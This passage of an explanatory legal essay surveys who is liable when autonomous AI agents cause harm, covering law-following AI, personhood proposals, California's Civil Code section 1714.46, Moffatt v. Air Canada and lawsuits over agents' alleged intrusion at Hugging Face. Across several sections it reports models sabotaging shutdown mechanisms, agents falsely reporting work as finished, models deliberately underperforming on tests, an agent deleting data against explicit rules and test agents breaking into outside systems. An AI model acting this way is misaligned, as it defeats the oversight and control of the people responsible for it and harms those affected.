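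Telling an agent to allow shutdown isn't enough. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most were more likely to do so when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. Such resistance appeared in only two of the 1,213 real incidents. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants a way to stop an agent that works independently of it, such as revoking the credentials that let its program use an account.

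Perez writes mainly about legislation and much more dangerous systems, but a court could adapt the questions to a dispute over paper. It would ask who could have stopped the agent, whether they had the authority and enough evidence to act, and whether they did. The user and the provider could probably both have stopped the paper agent, but neither had any reason to on day 20.

Stopping the agent the next morning wouldn't cancel the subscription either, so a right to cancel the contract would help this user more. Perez lists orders already placed and payments already made among the effects that no halt can undo. The interruption test is therefore more useful for preventing further harm than for deciding who pays for harm already done. Perez partly addresses this limit with a second set of safeguards, for containing and repairing harm when a stop fails or comes too late.

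### Legal duties for agents

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. Under the proposal, the law would treat a system as a "legal actor" if it can reason about its legal duties and change its behavior accordingly. A legal actor has duties and can take actions of its own but need not have any rights. The article takes no position on whether agents should also be legal persons.

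This departs from the Restatement's view that a program can't owe obligations and rejects the idea that an agent is only a tool. We blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, requiring it to do so would be reasonable.

A court would ask what duty applied and whether the agent's action violated it. The court would then consider whether the people behind the agent had met their own obligation to make it law-following. In the highest-stakes settings, especially government, a deployer would have to show that an agent follows the law before getting permission to use it. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when such requirements are justified in other settings.

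The paper agent would pass, because taking out an unwanted subscription is not illegal. A law-following agent should refuse to pay with money stolen from another department, but it could still make bad purchases that are lawful. The proposal addresses crimes and other wrongs, and does little for a user who complains that the agent misjudged what they wanted.

Many legal duties depend on a person's state of mind, and whether software can have one is disputed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is arguably, in large part, a disposition to pursue some end, which an AI system could have without any feelings. They add that courts can choose whichever way of attributing mental states best protects society. Getting agents to comply is the more serious difficulty. Some models ignored prohibitions in Kouremetis's tests, and a statute would not necessarily work better. O'Keefe and colleagues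 acknowledge that reliable compliance may be hard to achieve. That is a reason to test agents before deployment, but it also means that some would probably fail.

### A company for the agent

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes limited legal personhood for advanced AI systems. A system would act through an operating company set up for a defined purpose, which could own assets, make contracts and appear in court. A holding company under human control would sit above it. Brensing separates legal personhood from moral status, since corporations are legal persons but are not generally considered conscious.

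If the paper agent had such a company, the company would be the subscriber, and the seller could sue it for the $720. A court would check whether the purchase fell within the company's purpose and whether the company could pay. This arrangement is far too elaborate for buying printer paper, and Brensing has much more capable systems in mind. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) similarly would give qualified personhood only to the most deeply integrated of their three classes of AI system, and would govern simpler ones through stronger product liability.

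According to Brensing, Lynn LoPucki argues that companies run by algorithms would make it easier to evade responsibility and hide illegal activity. Ning and Ding cite Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant for a similar objection, which they call "responsibility laundering". Idaho and Utah have statutes declaring that AI is not a legal person.

Brensing replies that humans would remain ultimately liable through the holding company. But if the holding company must pay all the operating company's debts, the new legal person adds little beyond clearer records. If it doesn't have to, the objection still applies. The holding company might itself have limited liability, so a creditor could still find that no human owes anything. Requiring insurance or minimum capital would help, but the law could require those of the agent's owner without creating a company for the agent.

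### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares AI agents to animals. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he describes a Canine Agentic Framework with two dimensions, domesticity and dangerousness. Domesticity means how controllable an agent is and whether someone is responsible for it.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
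| **Domesticated** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pitbull: a military AI system |
| **Wild** | Fox: an agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an ownerless agent that empties a crypto wallet |

A court would look for an owner and then consider how much harm the agent could do. The paper agent could do little, much like a Pomeranian, but Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. If the paper agent's user left the company and the timer kept running, the agent would become what he calls the equivalent of a stray dog. He suggests websites could require agents to identify their owners, the digital equivalent of wearing a collar. A bank might refuse any agent that doesn't, while a store might let agents browse but not buy.

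The fox category shows a weakness in the framework. Weinstock says the agent that spread rumors had no owner, but Yao, describing what appears to be the same incident, reports that a human operator had given the agent broad freedom and hadn't reviewed the post. If so, the agent had an owner, and a court that classed it as wild too early would have excused the person most worth questioning. Weinstock's better example for wolves is a chain with thousands of layers of agents, in which nobody could connect the harm to any person.

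The comparison with animals also leaves out the developer. Gervais and Nay point out that people design an AI system's objectives and architecture, which nobody does for an animal. The owner is the obvious defendant when a Pomeranian bites someone, but the user of a shopping agent that signs a bad contract may have had much less influence over its behavior than the company that built it. The framework's advantage is that the law already holds owners responsible for animals whether or not the animals obey them, so an agent's disobedience would be no excuse.

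### Evidence, burden of proof and evasion

The proposals differ in ways that could matter more in court than their theories do. Where a proposal doesn't specify the burden of proof, the table uses the usual rule that the claimant bears it. The last column lists predictions of what a provider or owner might do, not documented practices.

| Proposal | Main evidence | Burden of proof | Easy way around it |
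|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | The agent's log | Claimant, but it can shift to whoever controlled an inadequate log | Add approval prompts that users click without reading |
| Gervais and Nay | The agent's behavior and design | Claimant, helped by adverse inferences if the defendant can't explain the system | Have the agent write plausible reasons for everything |
| Perez | Who controlled each site, and what they knew | For an emergency order, the agency must give reasons | Divide control so that no company can stop the whole system |
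| O'Keefe and colleagues | Tests of whether the agent follows the law | Deployer, before high-stakes use | Train the agent to do well on the tests |
| Brensing | Company records | Claimant | Leave the operating company with little money |
| Harvard Gazette | The owner's identity and the agent's capacity for harm | Claimant | Put more layers of agents between the owner and the act |

Logs are probably the most practical evidence, but their records of payments and approvals, which come from ordinary software, are more reliable than the subgoals stated by the model. Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting work as finished when it wasn't. Yao's distinction between collaborative planning and drift depends partly on stated subgoals, so an agent that explained every step as a means to the user's goal might never appear to drift.

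The burden of proof could easily decide a dispute over $720, since nobody will pay an expert to reconstruct the agent's choices for that amount. A user who has to prove that the design was defective will usually lose or never sue. If a missing log counts against the provider, it has a reason to keep a good one. Yao acknowledges that the company most likely to be sued has a conflict of interest if it controls the main evidence, and proposes tamper-evident storage and penalties for gaps. Lee and colleagues already advise companies to preserve records of an agent's permissions, approvals and settings at the time it acted.

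An advantage of Perez's test is that an inspector can trigger the stop and see whether the activity ends. Compliance tests are easier to game, because an agent might behave well only while being tested. Perez cites research in which models deliberately did badly on ability tests, and a model that can do that might also hide a willingness to break the law.

Approval prompts are the most likely way to get around Yao's test because they are so easy to add. Yao concedes that users may get used to them. A court should therefore ask for a record of what the user saw in each prompt, not just a log of clicks.

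## Rules that assign responsibility whether or not the system was autonomous

Disputes over approval prompts and an agent's stated subgoals matter less if the law makes the agent's independence irrelevant. California has done this by statute for civil lawsuits. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have reached similar results by treating a machine's answers as the company's own. These rules work well against a careless business but are much less useful when someone has to prove that a person meant to do wrong.

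### The defense that California removed

In October 2025 California's governor approved the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code from January 1, 2026. According to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

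The section defines AI in nearly the same words as the OECD, as a system that varies in its level of autonomy. It therefore covers both a chatbot that waits for questions and an agent that runs for a month, and a judge doesn't have to decide how autonomous either is.

The section removes one defense without creating a new claim. A note on Mondaq calls it "narrow but targeted". The plaintiff must still prove every element of the underlying claim, including, in a negligence case, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

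Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent manage a building's heating and tells it to reduce the bill. The agent turns the heating off during a cold week, a pipe freezes and bursts, and a tenant sues the landlord for the damage.

| The landlord's argument | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent turned the heating off by itself, so the landlord isn't responsible | No |
| The pipe had burst before the agent did anything | Yes, as evidence about causation |
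| No reasonable landlord would have expected the agent to do this | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The developer's latest update removed a minimum temperature | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

The foreseeability argument resembles the barred one, since the landlord would probably support both with the same log. But besides showing that the agent made the choice, the landlord has to persuade the court that a reasonable person would not have foreseen it. The tenant can reply that an agent with control of the boiler and orders to save money was quite likely to make that choice. The landlord's argument should also become harder to win as agents' misbehavior becomes better known.

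When Assembly Member Krell introduced the bill in the California Legislature in January 2025, it covered people who developed or used AI but not those who modified it, and it had no clause preserving other defenses. A landlord might reasonably have feared that a court would exclude any evidence of the agent's unexpected behavior. According to a legislative analysis, senators amended the bill in September to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available.

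The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 takes a similar but weaker approach to contracts. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that under the Act a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The court still has to find a reason to attribute the action to someone. Section 1714.46 likewise removes one reason not to hold the landlord responsible, but the tenant still has to show why the landlord is responsible.

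### Part of the website

The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) had no such statute to rely on. In a passage that the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) quotes, the tribunal called the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers could hold the airline to what a chatbot told them, as they could with an ordinary page.

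Air Canada apparently presented no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. Under the tribunal's reasoning, such evidence would hardly have mattered, because a more sophisticated chatbot would still have been part of the website.

However, the airline's liability required more than a wrong answer from its chatbot. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required five findings, as listed by the law firm Lerners: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt relied on the statement, and Moffatt lost money as a result. According to a second note carried by Mondaq, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also thought customers shouldn't have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

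A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could therefore argue in its defense that it had taken care. It is unclear how much testing would be enough, because the tribunal also thought it obvious that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its site.

The comparison with a web page works because the chatbot was answering the airline's customers on the airline's own site. It is less helpful for the paper-buying agent, which runs on a provider's model, acts for a user, and does its business on other companies' websites. A court would first have to decide whose "website" the agent was part of. (The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.)

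### Google's own words

A search engine traditionally has a stronger argument against liability than an airline, since most of what it displays comes from other people's websites. Google made this argument when two related publishing companies sued it over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the summaries described the publishers as "known for dubious business practices" for some searches that included words such as "scam".

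On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I, which also decided the GEMA cases, ruled against Google over its AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected its argument that users should check them. Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that they distinguished a summary from a list of links because the summary is new content. According to PPC Land, the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat specific false claims.

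Google argued that the summaries are designed to reflect information that already exists on the web, trying to shift responsibility to its sources and readers. It did not argue that the AI had acted alone. The judges' answer also makes the model's independence irrelevant, since Google would be responsible for the summary whether the model copied the accusation or made it up.

Security Management reports that the court also denied the summaries free-speech protection because they are the product of an algorithm. This can probably be reconciled with treating the summaries as Google's own statements when someone complains about them. A company can be responsible for what it publishes even if the text doesn't express anyone's opinion, much as a newspaper is responsible for a printing error that accuses the wrong person of a crime.

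The decision was not final when Google said it would appeal. It is also easier to use as a precedent for injunctions than for compensation, because German courts can generally order a company to stop making a false statement without finding anyone at fault, while a claim for damages usually requires fault.

### The FTC chairman's tool

At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, objected to language that presents AI agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson saw the language as a way for companies to avoid liability for what they had caused.

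Ferguson's position resembles the California statute, but his reasoning is almost the opposite. Section 1714.46 bars a company from using its agent's independence as a defense even if the agent really was independent, whereas Ferguson doubts that the independence is real. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his claim that when companies have described a system as out of control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. This claim applies the content condition much as the *Bockhorst* judges did.

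Ferguson's argument is therefore weakest where the log shows that the agent disobeyed. Brinsa gives the example of the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data without being told to. The company had given it explicit safety rules, so the deletion was forbidden and not just unpermitted.

Brinsa gives a better reason to hold people responsible in such a case: the agent never exceeded the access they had given it. Access isn't the same as permission, but whoever grants access decides how much damage a disobedient agent can do.

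Ferguson doesn't think new laws are needed yet. His remarks are not law, but he can act on them because the FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

He probably doesn't mean that AI companies should be liable for everything their products do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa summarizes the dissent, a provider whose product has lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025.

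### When nobody meant to break in

These rules work fairly well in consumer protection and negligence law because a company can deceive its customers or neglect its duties without intending to. They work less well in hacking law because the CFAA generally requires intentional access. When agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems in mid-2026, no human at either company had asked them to.

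Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the OpenAI incident would make them read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026)).

The substitution matters because a company can commit a crime through an employee, whose intent the law attributes to the company. An agent's records can contain something that looks like intent. According to a complaint summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), some of OpenAI's agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Those words would be powerful evidence of intent in an employee's email. But an agent isn't a person in law, so there is no guilty mind to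 attribute to the company unless a court accepts something like Gervais and Nay's proposal to infer intent from an agent's behavior.

Section 1714.46 bars the autonomy defense only in civil suits, so a prosecutor can't use it. Even in a civil suit, it doesn't stop a company from saying "none of us knew," because that claim doesn't blame the machine but denies something the plaintiff has to prove.

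The complaint that Bot Mutiny summarizes will test this point if the case gets far enough. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, over the intrusion at Hugging Face. The complaint relies on section 1714.46 and on the California computer-access statute that Amazon used against Perplexity. That statute covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's access. The word "causes" helps LASST because OpenAI started the tests, and section 1714.46 helps because OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the agents acted alone. But neither establishes that OpenAI acted knowingly.

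LASST therefore tries to prove knowledge from what happened before the intrusion. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. LASST says that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test environment offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, and that the intrusion happened a few days later. That would be good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness, but weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's computers.

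LASST may also have trouble with the words "harm to the plaintiff" in section 1714.46. Hugging Face hasn't sued, and LASST's claimed injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Can knowledge of the risk replace intent?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by CyberScoop, thinks companies will find it increasingly difficult to deny knowledge. The first company whose agent broke into something could say it hadn't known this was possible, but no company can say that after several incidents. This argument is persuasive about the general risk but less so about a statute that requires intentional access to a particular computer, because a driver who knows that accidents happen hasn't intended the next one. CyberScoop also quotes Justice Department guidance under which prosecutors must be ready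 to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized at the time.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest using a CFAA provision that covers recklessly caused damage. They argue that a company may have recklessly disregarded a known risk if it deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model some connection to outside networks. But the provision they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness about the access is therefore not enough, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access.

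Their best precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers. The program caused the damage without further direction from him, so the case shows that a person can be guilty of what software does after they release it. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, though not to damage them, whereas OpenAI's developers had tried to keep their agents away from outside systems.

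Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". A June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

The same gap exists for some civil wrongs. Suppose the paper-buying agent falsely tells a seller that the office is a registered charity and gets a discount. Fraud generally requires someone who knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the seller to rely on it. The user never saw the message, and the provider had never heard of the seller. The seller could instead claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, but would have to show that the user or the provider had been careless.

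California's attorney general has largely avoided the problem by suing OpenAI over its own conduct. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had disclosed only 27. If that is true, the state can build much of its case on what OpenAI's managers knew and told the public,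 without having to show that anyone wanted the intrusion.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply might show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for any of these laboratories to call the next incident unforeseeable.

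### Who pays, if not the machine?

The best reason for ignoring autonomy is that providers and the businesses that deploy agents control how autonomous the agents are, and could otherwise reduce their liability by supervising less. If they can't use autonomy as a defense, they have a reason to restrict access and keep good records. The tenant with the flooded apartment also doesn't have to pay an expert to testify about how independent the heating agent was.

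A rule against blaming the machine doesn't settle which person to blame. Section 1714.46 lists those who developed, modified or used the system without ranking them. Brinsa describes a case where this would matter. An employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent sends the customer somebody else's private information. All three contributed to the harm, but none of their actions would have caused it alone.

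*Moffatt* and the Munich case were easier because the victim had one obvious company to sue. LASST similarly describes OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer of its agents. PocketOS would have a harder case. If it sued in California, the companies behind its coding agent couldn't argue that the agent had acted autonomously, but they could argue that PocketOS had left the agent access to a credential that could delete its live data. PocketOS could reply that it had explicitly forbidden such actions. The court would have to compare the two sides' precautions, and the statute doesn't specify how.

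Critics could also object that the approach burdens people who couldn't have prevented the harm, such as a small business that rents an agent and can't inspect the model. This objection is fairly weak against section 1714.46, because a user who took reasonable care should still win a negligence case, though they may have to pay legal fees to do so.

The objection is much stronger against strict liability, which would make someone pay without proof of intent or carelessness. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summarized his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he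 plans a bill to make technology firms liable for their agents' attacks, which puts him at odds with much of his party. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Democrats also called for new rules in December, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing the laws it already had.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent for compensation, though not for criminal punishment. But it doesn't determine who should pay. When a laboratory tests its own model on its own computers, the laboratory is clearly responsible, and it is also the party best able to prevent the harm and insure against it. When a customer gives a rented agent the password to a water utility's controls, making either the customer or the developer pay for everything would leave the other with little reason to be careful. Congress would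 have to decide how to divide the cost between them, and the agent's degree of autonomy might then matter again as evidence of how much each of them had controlled.
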